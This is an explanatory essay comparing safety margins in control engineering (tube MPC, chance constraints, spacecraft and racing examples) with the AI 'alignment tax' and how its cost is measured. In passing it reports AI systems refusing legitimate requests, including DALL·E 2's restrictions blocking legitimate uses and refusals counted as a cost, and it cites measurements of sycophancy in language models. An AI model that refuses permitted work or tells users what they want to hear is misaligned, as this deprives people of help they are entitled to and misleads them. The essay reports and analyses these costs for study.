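# How much capability strict safety constraints cost, and who decides to pay it

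## What a safety margin is and what the alignment tax counts

A safety margin is the distance a system keeps from a limit so that disturbances do not carry it past. Drivers leave one behind the car in front, and engineers leave one between the load a bridge will carry and the load that would break it. These margins make the driver arrive later and the bridge need more steel. The corresponding tradeoff in artificial intelligence is called the "alignment tax". It is the performance given up, or the extra money or time needed, to build an AI system that reliably does what people intend, compared with a system built without that care. Control engineers, who design the software that steers machines and runs factories, can often calculate the tradeoff a margin requires. AI developers mostly have to measure it, one model and one test at a time. Anyone who builds or regulates AI systems has to ask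 how much capability is lost for a given level of safety, and who decides whether to accept that loss.

### A cart that must stop before a wall

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, works through a small case in which a cart rolls toward a wall and must stop short of it. The case illustrates five terms that control engineers use. The state is what the controller needs to know about the cart at a given moment, which is its position and speed. The input is what the controller can choose, here acceleration or braking of up to 2 meters per second squared (m/s²). A constraint is a limit the system must respect, such as not passing the wall. The objective is a score for how well the cart does its job. Lee's objective adds up penalties for distance from a target position, for speed and for harsh acceleration or braking,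 and the controller looks for the inputs that make the sum smallest. A disturbance is anything that makes the cart's motion differ from the prediction, such as a slope in the floor, a worn brake or an error in the model of the cart.

A cart moving at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs v²/(2a) meters to stop. At 1 m/s and 2 m/s², that is 0.25 m. With perfect predictions, the cart could be 25 cm from the wall, moving at 1 m/s, and still stop in time.

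Now suppose that disturbances can carry the cart up to 5 cm farther than predicted. The controller has to plan as though the wall were 5 cm nearer. Engineers call this constraint tightening, and the 5 cm is the safety margin. At the same point, the cart now has only 20 cm of usable room, so its highest permissible speed is √(2 × 2 × 0.20), or 0.89 m/s, about 11% lower than before. That loss is conservatism, the performance given up to keep a guarantee. *Iterative Learning Predictive Control for Constrained Uncertain Systems* (2025) notes that tightening usually hurts performance, and looks for the smallest tightening that still keeps the system within its limits. If a crude analysis had led the engineer to use a 10 cm margin where 5 cm would do, the speed would fall to 0.77 m/s. The additional loss would be excess conservatism, which a better method recovers under the same guarantee.

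The controller in Lee's example uses model predictive control (MPC), a method that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) traces to chemical engineering in the 1970s. At each step, the controller estimates the current state, computes the best sequence of inputs for the next several steps, and applies only the first. It then measures the result and plans again, so if the wall moves or the brakes turn out weaker than expected, the next plan accounts for the change.

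Replanning alone does not keep the cart safe. In Lee's example, a cart moving at 1 m/s is 15 cm from the tightened limit, and no permitted braking can maintain the clearance, however often the controller replans. A plan can also respect every limit over the steps it covers but end in a state from which the cart cannot stop safely. Guaranteeing safety requires a margin and an argument that the margin is large enough. Robust forms of MPC, such as tube MPC, provide both for disturbances up to a stated size.

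### Hard constraints and chance constraints

A hard constraint must hold for every disturbance in a stated set. For the cart, the set is every push that adds 5 cm or less. The guarantee doesn't cover a push that adds 7 cm, so the cart may hit the wall even if the proof is correct.

A chance constraint may be broken with at most a stated probability, written ε. Suppose the cart overshoots by more than 3 cm in one trial out of a hundred. An engineer who accepts ε = 0.01 can then use a 3 cm margin, which raises the permissible speed at the 25 cm point from 0.89 to 0.94 m/s and recovers about two fifths of the lost speed.

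*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) arranges these as levels of safety. A chance constraint becomes a hard one when the required probability of staying within the limit reaches 1. A soft constraint ranks below both. The system may break it but incurs a penalty in its objective, which encourages safe behavior without guaranteeing it.

The choice of level depends on the consequences of a single failure. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where one violation is catastrophic, as with collisions in autonomous driving or voltage limits in power grids, but adds that they require accurate models and a tolerance for conservatism. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) says that under random disturbances, requiring certainty often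 produces overly restrictive behavior or leaves no permissible action. For example, no finite margin would guarantee safety if pushes on the cart could be arbitrarily large.

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure. Lee warns that limiting this probability at each step does not impose the same limit over a whole run.

### The alignment tax

Wiktionary's earliest citation for *alignment tax* is an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a possible tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and having one that is competent. The tax is the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment."

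If the alignment tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If alignment removes all of a system's performance, the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Most people who use the term expect a tax somewhere in between, and Christiano distinguished two responses to it. One is to pay the tax, by persuading individual developers to accept it or coordinating so that all of them do. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align.

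Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the researcher time, computing and human feedback that alignment takes. Leike guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost roughly 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, but OpenAI could do it in three by the time Leike wrote.

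Leike also proposed measuring lost performance as extra computing. If the aligned model scores lower than the unaligned one on some task, the tax is the percentage of additional computing it needs, while answering, to match the unaligned model's score. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike's other example is a model that needs the best of four answers on 10% of tasks, which he counts as a 40% tax. That is right if the four attempts come on top of a first one. If the first attempt is among the four, only three are extra and the tax is 30%.

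These figures describe one system at one time. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed treating the tax as a function of how capable a technology is and how much risk people will accept from it. If capability work and safety work are both measured in money, the tax is the ratio of safety spending to capability spending. A technology that took $100 million to develop and needs $10 million of safety work has a tax of 10%. For some problems, little safety work remains after that. Error-correcting codes, for example, solved the problem of noisy signals once and cost little to apply, so the tax may have fallen to 1% by the time development spending reaches $1 billion. In computer security, each new layer of infrastructure gives attackers new ways in, so the tax can stay at 10% or rise.

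Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax on a typical technology to peak and then settle at a lower level, and guesses that for AI the peak comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Each level of accepted risk has its own curve. For a well-understood problem the curves lie close together, so extra safety takes few extra resources. They lie far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is, which may be the case for AI.

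*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) makes a related idea measurable. For each kind of risk, the paper fixes a safety target and models the effort needed to reach it as B = a × N^α, where N is the model's size or capability. If the safety budget grows in proportion to N, the effort needed takes up a shrinking share of that budget when α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1.

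The first measured exponents are mostly below 1. Canale reanalyzed public data on classifiers built from Pythia, a family of small open language models, and found an exponent of 0.60 for the computing needed to keep attackers' success rate under 10%. At that rate, a model ten times larger would need about four times the defensive computing. On Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions, although the exponents rose toward 1 among the larger models. The exponent for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was 0.89, but this estimate was too uncertain to classify. Canale makes no claim about the most capable current models. Extrapolating to larger models could also mislead, because Canale proves that if the total effort is a sum of several such power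 laws, fits on small models underestimate the exponent for large ones.

### Compared with what

Every alignment tax is a difference between a system with safety constraints and a baseline system, and the choice of baseline can change the size of that difference and even its sign. Three baselines are common.

| Baseline | The cart with a 5 cm margin | An AI model with safety measures |
|---|---|---|
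| The same system without the constraint | 11% slower (0.89 against 1 m/s) | Ability lost through the measures |
| A rival's less safe system | 5% slower than a rival with a 3 cm margin | Customers who may go elsewhere |
| No deployment | 0.89 m/s faster than a parked cart | A usable product where there was none |

The alignment tax can be measured by comparing a system with the same system without the safety constraint, but AI researchers do not agree on which earlier version to use. *SAVeR²* (2026), which studies models trained to reason in writing before they answer, defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the model just before safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures it from the pretrained model, before any later training. Suppose a pretrained model scores 50 on a test, reasoning training raises its score to 70, and safety training lowers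 it to 66. The tax is 4 points by the first definition and minus 16 by the second.

The alignment tax is sometimes negative in practice. In human evaluations that Leike's post cites, people on average preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the plain GPT-3 with 175 billion, because a pretrained model is not trained to help and takes effort to steer. Leike adds that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may add to the tax.

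Companies tend to care more about how their system compares with a rival's. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had earlier used nearly the same three categories as Leike (performance, cost and date) but measured each against competing systems. This comparison is the one that matters for sales, but it is also the hardest to interpret because rival products differ in many ways besides safety. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator launched with cautious restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and were more widely adopted, though Leike grants that this is only a correlation.

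When a developer would not have released a system without safeguards, the right comparison for the safeguarded version is no release at all. In June 2026 Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models), released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. *Behold Mythos!* describes the two as identical apart from Fable's limits on use, so compared with Mythos 5, the safeguards reduce capability on those topics, where users get the weaker model's answers. But Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had at first judged models of this class too dangerous to release because of their skill at finding security weaknesses. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had considered no existing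 safeguards sufficient less than three months before it released the public version. Compared with no release, the safeguards have a negative alignment tax, because they allowed Anthropic to offer the public a model it had been holding back.

A company can abuse this reasoning by claiming that it would never have released the unrestricted version, and so present any safeguard as sacrificing nothing. The claim is believable from Anthropic because it restricted access first.

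How much a percentage tax matters also depends on what it is a percentage of. Leike thought that a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can switch easily. In the same post, he accepted a 1,000% tax on using AI for alignment research. If that research would otherwise take computing worth 1% of a new system's development cost, the tax would raise its share to only 11%.

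### The units

Engineers and AI developers report the cost of safety in five main units, which do not convert freely into one another.

- Performance lost: the cart's speed, or a model's score on a test.
- Operating region lost, meaning the situations that a system must now avoid altogether. With a 5 cm margin, a cart at 1 m/s needs 30 cm to stop, so it may no longer travel at that speed 27 cm from the wall, although without the margin it could.
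- Compute, the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Leike's conversion turns some performance losses into this unit.
- Delay. Yudkowsky has argued that a careful project would normally need at least 50% more time than one that cuts every corner, or two years more, whichever is less. In a race that the earliest system wins, delay is almost the only cost that counts: Kokotajlo imagines a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price, and which loses because it arrives 100 days late.
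- Legitimate requests refused. Standard tests of ability can miss these entirely, and extra computing does not recover them if the model refuses on every attempt.

Control theory is a useful place to begin because an engineer can compute both what a safety margin guarantees and how much performance it gives up. For the cart, one short formula shows how much speed is lost for each centimeter of margin, before anyone has built the cart, and the same model shows which disturbances the margin covers. Both results are only as good as the model and the stated set of disturbances. A language model has no comparable formula and no agreed measure of how far an answer is from a harmful one, so developers have to estimate the protection and the lost capability by testing. How far the comparison with control theory holds for AI is a separate question.

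## Computing what a worst-case guarantee costs

The cart's 5 cm margin covered everything that could go wrong between one plan and the stop. Most machines face a new disturbance at every step, and the effects add up. Tube MPC calculates their largest combined effect when feedback keeps correcting them. It then keeps that much room free around the plan, so the machine gives up the use of that room in exchange for the guarantee.

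### Building the tube

The engineer starts from the model x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, where x is the current state, x⁺ is the state one step later, u is the input and w is the disturbance. A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the input changes it. The state must stay in a set X and the input in a set U. The engineer knows only that w lies in some set W.

The controller plans as though there were no disturbances, with planned states z and planned inputs v that follow z⁺ = Az + Bv. Disturbances will push the real state x away from this plan, so the controller computes the error e = x − z and applies u = v + Ke, the planned input plus a correction proportional to the error. The feedback gain K sets the strength of the correction.

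Subtracting the plan's equation from the real one gives

e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w.

The error behaves the same way whatever the plan is, so the engineer can bound it once, in advance.

With a suitable K, each step shrinks the old error while the disturbance adds new error. The two effects balance in a set Z, where any error inside Z stays there for every disturbance in W. Engineers call Z a robust invariant set. The tube is made by placing a copy of Z at each point on the planned path.

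The plan now needs tighter limits so that the real system stays within the true ones. A planned state z is acceptable only if z + e lies in X for every e in Z. The set of acceptable states is written X ⊖ Z (X "minus" Z). Corrections also use some of the available input, so the planned inputs must lie in U ⊖ KZ. Without this tighter input limit, the plan might use the full engine or the full brakes and leave nothing for corrections.

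A plan can respect every limit and still end where the system can no longer stop safely, as could happen with the cart. Tube MPC rules this out with its last ingredient, a requirement that the plan end in a terminal set. This is a region in which some simple rule keeps the planned state inside the tightened limits forever. For the cart, the terminal set could be every state in which it is standing still short of the tightened wall.

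The terminal set also ensures that a controller with a plan now will have one at the next step. Suppose the current plan runs through z₀, z₁ and so on to z_N. After one step, the real state is somewhere within Z of z₁, because the error never leaves Z. The controller can drop the first step of the old plan, keep the rest, and add one more step at the end by following the terminal rule. This new plan respects every limit. The controller will usually find a better plan, but it can always use this one, so it cannot run out of plans as long as the disturbances stay in W.

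The best response to a disturbance might depend on the whole situation. However, *Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty* (Bujarbaruah, Rosolia and colleagues, 2022) explains that finding the best possible policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently as problems grow. Tube MPC restricts the feedback to simple forms, such as one fixed K, so that a computer can find a plan in time. Some conservatism therefore comes from this restriction and would remain even if the engineer knew the disturbances exactly.

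### A worked example

One example is a system whose next state is x⁺ = x + u + w, where the state x, the input u and the disturbance w are single numbers. The state must satisfy |x| ≤ 1 and the input must satisfy |u| ≤ 0.5. The disturbance satisfies |w| ≤ 0.1.

With K = −0.5, the error follows e⁺ = 0.5e + w. Each step halves the old error and w adds up to 0.1, so the worst case is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …, which approaches 0.2. An error of 0.2 becomes at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, so Z is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2. The plan must therefore keep |x| ≤ 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Corrections need up to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of input, which leaves the plan |u| ≤ 0.4.

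Suppose the task is to get from 0 to as near 1 as possible. The plan moves by 0.4 twice and stops at 0.8. If every disturbance pushes forward by the full 0.1, the real state goes to 0.5, then 0.95, then 0.975, and keeps approaching 1 without passing it. A planner without margins would have moved by 0.5 twice and aimed for 1. With the same pushes and feedback, the system would have reached 1.15 on the second step. If the first push had gone backward instead, the correction would have required an input of 0.55, which is more than the system can supply. In this task, the guarantee reduces both the planned distance and the planned speed by 20%.

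Other choices of K and of the disturbance give other prices:

| Largest disturbance | K | Largest error | State limit for the plan | Input limit for the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | −1.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With K = −1, each correction removes all of the old error, leaving only the newest disturbance. No controller can do better here. It must set its input before the next disturbance arrives, so the state is always uncertain by 0.1, and cancelling a steady disturbance of 0.1 always takes 0.1 of input. The drop from 0.9 to 0.8 under K = −0.5 is therefore excess conservatism. Feedback stronger than K = −1 is worse, because the corrections overshoot and the system uses input to undo them.

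When the disturbance can reach 0.5 and K = −0.5, the tube fills the whole permitted range, so the only possible plan is to stay at zero with a planned input of zero. The guarantee still holds, because the real state stays between −1 and 1, but the system can do no work. Switching to K = −1 frees some room, but the plan still cannot move because the corrections may need all of the available input. If the disturbance can exceed 0.5, no controller can guarantee that the state stays within its limits, because a steady push would eventually carry it past one of them even with the input fully opposing the push.

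### A pendulum on which the guarantee looked free

*Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fici, Wahby and colleagues, 2026) compared three controllers on a small two-wheeled balancing robot, like a Segway. The simplest, a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), applies a fixed feedback gain and clips the result at the motor's limit of 2.2 volts. The others were ordinary MPC, planning 20 steps ahead, and MPC with a tube sized for disturbances of up to 0.075 volts. The researchers simulated each controller from 5,000 random starting states, with the robot rolling at up to 1 m/s and leaning by up to 1.5 radians (86 degrees), and counted how often the robot regained its balance.

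All three recovered from 58.48% of the starts, so the tube had no measurable cost.

The set-up explains a good deal of this. The assumed disturbance was about 3% of the motor's limit, so the tube was thin. Both planners also treated the limits on speed (0.5 m/s) and lean (0.75 radians) as soft constraints, and tightening a soft constraint does not rule out any starting state. If the random starts were spread evenly, only about a quarter of them began inside both limits, and more than half of the recoveries must have begun outside at least one. The experiment is decent evidence that a thin tube does not hurt recovery on this robot, but it does not measure how much capability is lost under a hard guarantee. The tests on the physical robot used only LQR, so they provide no evidence on this point.

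In the same study, however, the region in which the researchers could mathematically certify recovery was very small compared with the region in which the simulated robot recovered. An operator who stayed within the certified region would give up most of the robot's real ability.

### A spacecraft that needed the margin

*Horizon-Dependent Tube MPC for Spacecraft Rendezvous on Elliptical Orbits* (Iskender, 2026) gives the most detailed published calculation of how much capability is lost to a worst-case guarantee. It simulates a spacecraft orbiting Mars that starts 15 km behind its target and has to reach a point 1 km behind it. The spacecraft must stay within 500 m of the line of approach on each side and keep its speed along each axis under 3 m/s. It can fire its thrusters once every 200 seconds. At the medium level of difficulty, disturbances change its position by up to 20 m and its velocity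 by up to 0.2 m/s at each step, and its thrust may be off by 5%.

The textbook tube in the worked example has the same width at every step. Iskender's controller restarts its plan from the measured state each time, so its tube starts at zero width and widens over the following steps.

The comparison controller was an ordinary MPC with a fixed margin of 100 m on the sides of the corridor, a round number that a designer without tube theory might choose. Each controller ran against the same 300 disturbance sequences at each level. A run counted as safe if the spacecraft stayed within every limit and arrived within 50 m and 0.5 m/s of its goal.

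| Level of disturbance | Safe runs, tube | Safe runs, fixed margin | Fuel, tube (m/s) | Fuel, fixed margin (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 95% | 0% | 31.1 | 29.7 |
| Medium | 95% | 0% | 35.4 | 36.5 |
| Extreme | 3% | 0% | 89.5 | 49.2 |

(Engineers measure a spacecraft's fuel use by the total change of speed that its thrusters produce.)

At the medium level, the tube took up 14% of the corridor's half-width on one axis and 19% on the other. Most of that space is there to cover uncertainty in the thrust. The largest permitted burn is 5 m/s, so a 5% error comes to 0.25 m/s and puts the spacecraft 50 m off course by the next burn, 200 seconds later. Iskender's bound allows for a burn that large at every step, so the margin is wider than most steps require.

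The guarantee restricts speed more than it restricts the corridor. Iskender's worst-case bound on the speed error is about 1.1 m/s, so late in each plan the controller may use only 1.9 of the permitted 3 m/s, a loss of 37%. Fuel use still hardly changed, and the spacecraft reached its goal in every run at the light and medium levels. The guarantee mostly removed speeds that the spacecraft did not need, since a simulated approach covers 14 km in 12,000 seconds, an average of 1.2 m/s. The same tube would have reduced performance more on a mission that had to move faster.

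The gap between 95% and 0% overstates the difference between the two controllers. Most of the broken limits were speed limits, and the fixed margin that Iskender gave the comparison controller was zero for speed along the line of approach. With a round-number margin for speed as well, that controller might have done much better than 0%. The count also treats all breaches alike, regardless of size. In a run with no disturbances, both controllers were counted as failing because they exceeded the speed limit by about 3 mm/s.

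The 95% figure is not a guarantee either. The simulations left out the terminal set because the software could not enforce it exactly, so the proof that a plan always exists did not apply to them. At the medium level, the controller had no permitted plan an average of 0.7 times per run. When this happened, it switched to a backup, a clipped LQR that does not account for the corridor.

At the extreme level this happened 9.5 times per run, and the result was worse than having no tube. The tube controller's typical worst excursion was 1,960 m beyond a limit, compared with 0.5 m for the controller with the fixed margin. The backup caused the excursions, but anyone who uses a tube controller also relies on whatever takes over when the tube fails. Iskender argues that the handover at least makes the loss of the guarantee visible. That is useful if an operator is watching and can act on it.

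### What sets the price

The cost of a worst-case guarantee depends most on the size of the disturbances, including model errors. Bongard, Jank and colleagues (2026) state in *Robust Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control for Autonomous Racing on Three-Dimensional Tracks* that the margin can shrink as the model gets closer to the real vehicle. They simulated a race car on the Monza circuit at up to 255 km/h with three versions of the same controller. One used a model of a flat track, one included the track's slopes and banking, and one also included how changes in slope press the car into the road or lift it. The version with the most detailed model kept the car closest to its planned path and stable at higher cornering forces.

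The shape of the orbit also affects how much of the corridor the guarantee uses up. On nearly circular orbits around the Earth and the Moon, Iskender's tube took up less than 1% of the corridor. On a long, thin transfer orbit around the Earth, it took up about 30%. A spacecraft on that orbit sweeps around the Earth about 41 times as fast at its lowest point as at its highest, so a small error there grows much more between one burn and the next. The share of safe runs at the medium level fell to 24% on this orbit.

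Feedback stops errors from accumulating. With no feedback (K = 0), the error in the worked example grows by 0.1 at every step and covers the whole permitted range after ten. In *Disturbance-aware minimum-time planning strategies for motorsport vehicles with probabilistic safety certificates*, Gulisano, Masoni and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of feedback on lap time, though they used chance constraints instead of worst-case ones. They simulated part of the Barcelona-Catalunya circuit and tightened the track-edge and tire-grip limits. A planner that accounted for the driver's later corrections lost less time than one that let uncertainty grow uncorrected over its planning window. Both met the required level of safety, while the fastest plan without margins did not.

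A margin at the edge of the track slows the car by forcing it into a tighter curve. For a given amount of grip, the car's maximum speed is proportional to the square root of the curve's radius, so a 10% smaller radius lowers that speed by about 5%. *LPV-MPC for Lateral Control in Full-Scale Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a real car whose team chose a cautious line with wide margins at the edges. On this tighter line, at about 70 m/s (250 km/h), the car cornered at up to 27 m/s², nearly three times the acceleration of gravity.

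Feedback that keeps a system safe can also improve its performance. *Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing* (2026) tested three steering controllers with and without an extra system that keeps the car from spinning. With the system, two controllers set faster laps and the third matched its earlier best. Without it, the fastest lap came at the last setting before the car spun, so a tester raising the limits step by step could not tell whether the next step would gain time or make the car spin.

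Corrections also need control effort in reserve, because a system that already uses all of it cannot respond. Bongard, Krieger and Lohmann (2026), in *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis*, show this on a simulated hairpin at the Yas Marina circuit, where they halved the rear tires' maximum grip on one stretch of the corner. The controller without margins had entered at close to the requested speed with its tires already at their limit, and the car spun and did not recover. The controller with a tube had entered more slowly and recovered from the slide. It also handled tire changes much larger than those it was designed for, which the researchers take as a sign that their tube is wider than necessary. Its typical planning step took slightly longer, 2.2 milliseconds instead of 1.9.

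The shape of the set matters once there is more than one number to track. In the worked example, Z is an interval and the calculation is exact. A spacecraft has three positions and three speeds, and their errors are related, so certain combinations never occur. Iskender's tube is a box, which bounds each number separately and therefore includes some of these impossible combinations. It needs only simple arithmetic, which suits a flight computer. On the corridor's cross-track axis, which runs sideways to the plane of the orbit, the box takes up 71 m. The paper compares this with 29 m for a many-sided shape that follows the errors closely and 32 to 41 m for three other shapes. Only the 71 m was calculated for this spacecraft. Iskender estimated the other figures by scaling it with ratios from earlier literature and did not build those tubes. If those estimates are about right, more than half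 of the room lost on that axis is excess conservatism.

A less wasteful tube does not always perform better. Iskender also ran a textbook tube that keeps its full width from the first step. At the light and medium levels, it used about 9% less fuel than the new tube, with a similar share of safe runs. Its stricter early limits happened to steer the spacecraft closer to the middle of the corridor. The new tube did better at the extreme level, where it left no permitted plan on about 9 steps per run, compared with about 32 for the textbook tube.

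Bujarbaruah and colleagues measured the capability lost to a guarantee by the range of starting states from which a controller can keep it. In their numerical example, the range for their method was about 4% larger than for one existing tube MPC and about 12 times larger than for a constrained LQR. An estimate of the capability lost to safety may therefore depend more on the engineer's method than on the guarantee.

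### When the guarantee leaves no permitted action

In the worked example with a disturbance of 0.5, the system could keep its guarantee only by planning to do nothing. Robots that move among people run into the same difficulty, which Trautman and Krause (2010) called the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless evasive moves.

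Someone who walks at 1.4 m/s in an unknown direction could be anywhere in a circle of about one square meter after 0.4 seconds. In a crowd with one person per square meter, the areas of these circles add up to about the area of the whole floor. A planner that must avoid every place where a person might be therefore has almost nowhere to go after the first 0.4 seconds of its plan.

Trautman and Krause concluded that robots freeze because their planners leave out cooperation, and that the forecasts for individual people and the uncertainty in them have little to do with it. People in a crowd make room for one another, so a gap that is too narrow now may open when the robot moves toward it. A planner that predicts each person's movement as though the robot were not there cannot account for this, however accurate its forecasts. In the language of tubes, it treats people as disturbances when they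 are partly responding to the robot.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, later tested the idea in 488 runs through crowds. At close to one person per square meter, a robot that expected people to cooperate did about as well as one that a human steered by remote control. An advanced planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one, and a simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square meter. So the planner with the more pessimistic model of the crowd was also more dangerous, and widening its margins would not have helped because that model could not represent people stepping aside.

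## Choosing an allowed failure rate

When disturbances could reach 0.5 in the worked example, the controller's only feasible plan was to stay put. An engineer who cannot shrink the disturbances can relax the guarantee by replacing the hard constraint with a chance constraint. How much more the controller can then do depends on the allowed failure rate ε, and at least as much on what the engineer knows about rare, large errors. Choosing ε means judging the consequences of failure, and the engineer often should not make that judgment alone.

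Chance constraints suit limits where the damage depends on how often the system breaks them. *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2013) gives two examples. A room can occasionally be too warm without much harm, and high stress in a wind turbine's blades shortens their life if it happens too often.

### From a failure rate to a margin

Suppose the limit is h, the planned value is z and the actual value is z + e, where e is a random error that averages zero. The system breaks the limit when e is larger than the margin m = h − z. If the allowed failure rate is ε, the smallest acceptable m is the value that e exceeds with probability ε.

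If the error follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ, then

m = σ·Φ⁻¹(1−ε),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

Often the engineer knows the error's mean and variance but not its shape. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, covers every distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². It puts the probability of an error of m or more at no more than σ²/(σ² + m²). Setting this equal to ε and solving for m gives

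m = σ·√((1−ε)/ε).

No smaller margin works for every error distribution. At ε = 1%, for example, the error might be 9.95σ in one trial out of 100 and −0.1σ in the other 99.

The table shows the results of both formulas for the cart from the beginning, when it is 25 cm from the wall and σ = 1 cm. Without a margin, its top speed there is 1 m/s.

| Allowed failure rate | Margin, Gaussian error | Top speed | Margin, only mean and variance known | Top speed |
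|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84σ | 0.98 m/s | 2σ | 0.96 m/s |
| 5% | 1.64σ | 0.97 m/s | 4.36σ | 0.91 m/s |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 0.95 m/s | 9.95σ | 0.78 m/s |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | 0.90 m/s | 1,000σ | The cart cannot be there |

If the error is Gaussian, lowering the allowed failure rate from 5% to one in a million makes failures 50,000 times rarer and the margin less than three times as wide. Not knowing the tail of the distribution can reduce speed more than a stricter failure rate does. An engineer who accepts a 5% failure rate without knowing the distribution's shape gives up about as much speed as one who knows the error is Gaussian and allows only one failure in a million.

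Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, simulated a controller that uses only the mean and variance of the disturbances. They limited the sum of the failure probabilities at each step, with each step counting 10% less than the one before. They set the limit at 3.5 out of a possible 10, but over 1,000 simulated runs the total was only about 0.83. The simulated disturbances were Gaussian, so a controller designed for Gaussian disturbances could have used more of the allowance. The researchers attribute the gap to Chebyshev's inequality. In exchange, their guarantee holds for disturbances with any distribution and no maximum size.

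An engineer can also do without the exact shape of the errors' probability distribution if there are many errors, each has a known maximum, and they are independent. Bertsimas and Sim (2004) showed this for optimization problems with uncertain data, such as a production plan whose material needs may differ from the estimates. The "price" in their title, *The Price of Robustness*, is the profit (or other objective) lost by choosing a plan that still works when the data are wrong. In control, the corresponding loss is called conservatism.

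A plan that allows for all n errors reaching their worst values at once is safe but gives up a lot of performance. Bertsimas and Sim let the planner choose a number Γ and protect the plan against any Γ of the errors reaching their worst values. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the plan fails with probability at most e^(−Γ²/2n), even though more than Γ of them may be off. For 100 errors of up to 1 unit each, full protection needs a margin of 100. A margin of 31 brings the probability of failure below 1%, and 53 brings it below one in a million, because independent errors mostly cancel. The remaining 47 units are almost never needed unless the errors have a common cause.

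### One step or a whole run

With a failure rate of 0.1% per step, the probability of at least one failure over 1,000 independent steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Keeping that probability to 1% requires a rate of about 0.001% per step. This stricter rate widens the margin from 3.09σ to 4.26σ if errors are Gaussian, and from about 32σ to about 315σ if the engineer knows only the mean and variance.

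Engineers often treat the failure rate for the whole run as a risk budget and divide it among the steps, or among several limits. This works because, by Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. The method wastes part of the budget when failures overlap. If one gust of wind breaks three limits at once, the sum counts it three times.

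The shares don't have to be equal. Suppose a 20% budget covers two limits, and only one of them restricts the system's performance. Equal shares of 10% require a margin of 1.28σ on each. Giving 19% to the limit that restricts performance reduces its margin to 0.88σ. The other limit then needs a margin of 2.33σ for the remaining 1%, but it has ample room for that.

*A Stochastic Tube-Based MPC Framework with Hard Input Constraints* (Karam, Tacchi-Bénard and Fiacchini, 2026) tests equal shares. It compares two controllers over 1,000 simulated runs of a chemical reactor, both with a total failure rate of at most 20%. The paper's proposed controller uses a single tube for all the limits, wide enough that the error will probably stay inside it. The other controller adjusts its feedback at every step and divides the 20% equally among the limits. The table gives each controller's average cost, a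 score that penalizes distance from the target and control effort.

| Limits on the reactor | Tube controller | Controller with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| One | 77.1 | 67.0 |
| Three | 77.1 | 88.8 |
| Five | 77.1 | No permitted plan |
| One, stricter, with a different starting state | 114.0 | 57.5 |

When the allowed failure rate was split equally among the limits, going from one limit to three raised the cost by a third. Each limit's share fell from 20% to 6.67%, which would widen a Gaussian margin from 0.84σ to 1.50σ. Karam and colleagues attribute the increase to this split. The extra limits themselves probably did not restrict the reactor much, since the tube controller's cost did not change. Unequal shares might have helped, but finding the best shares and the best feedback together is a hard optimization problem, and the comparison controller already needed 146 milliseconds per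 step with three limits, against about 1.6 for the tube controller.

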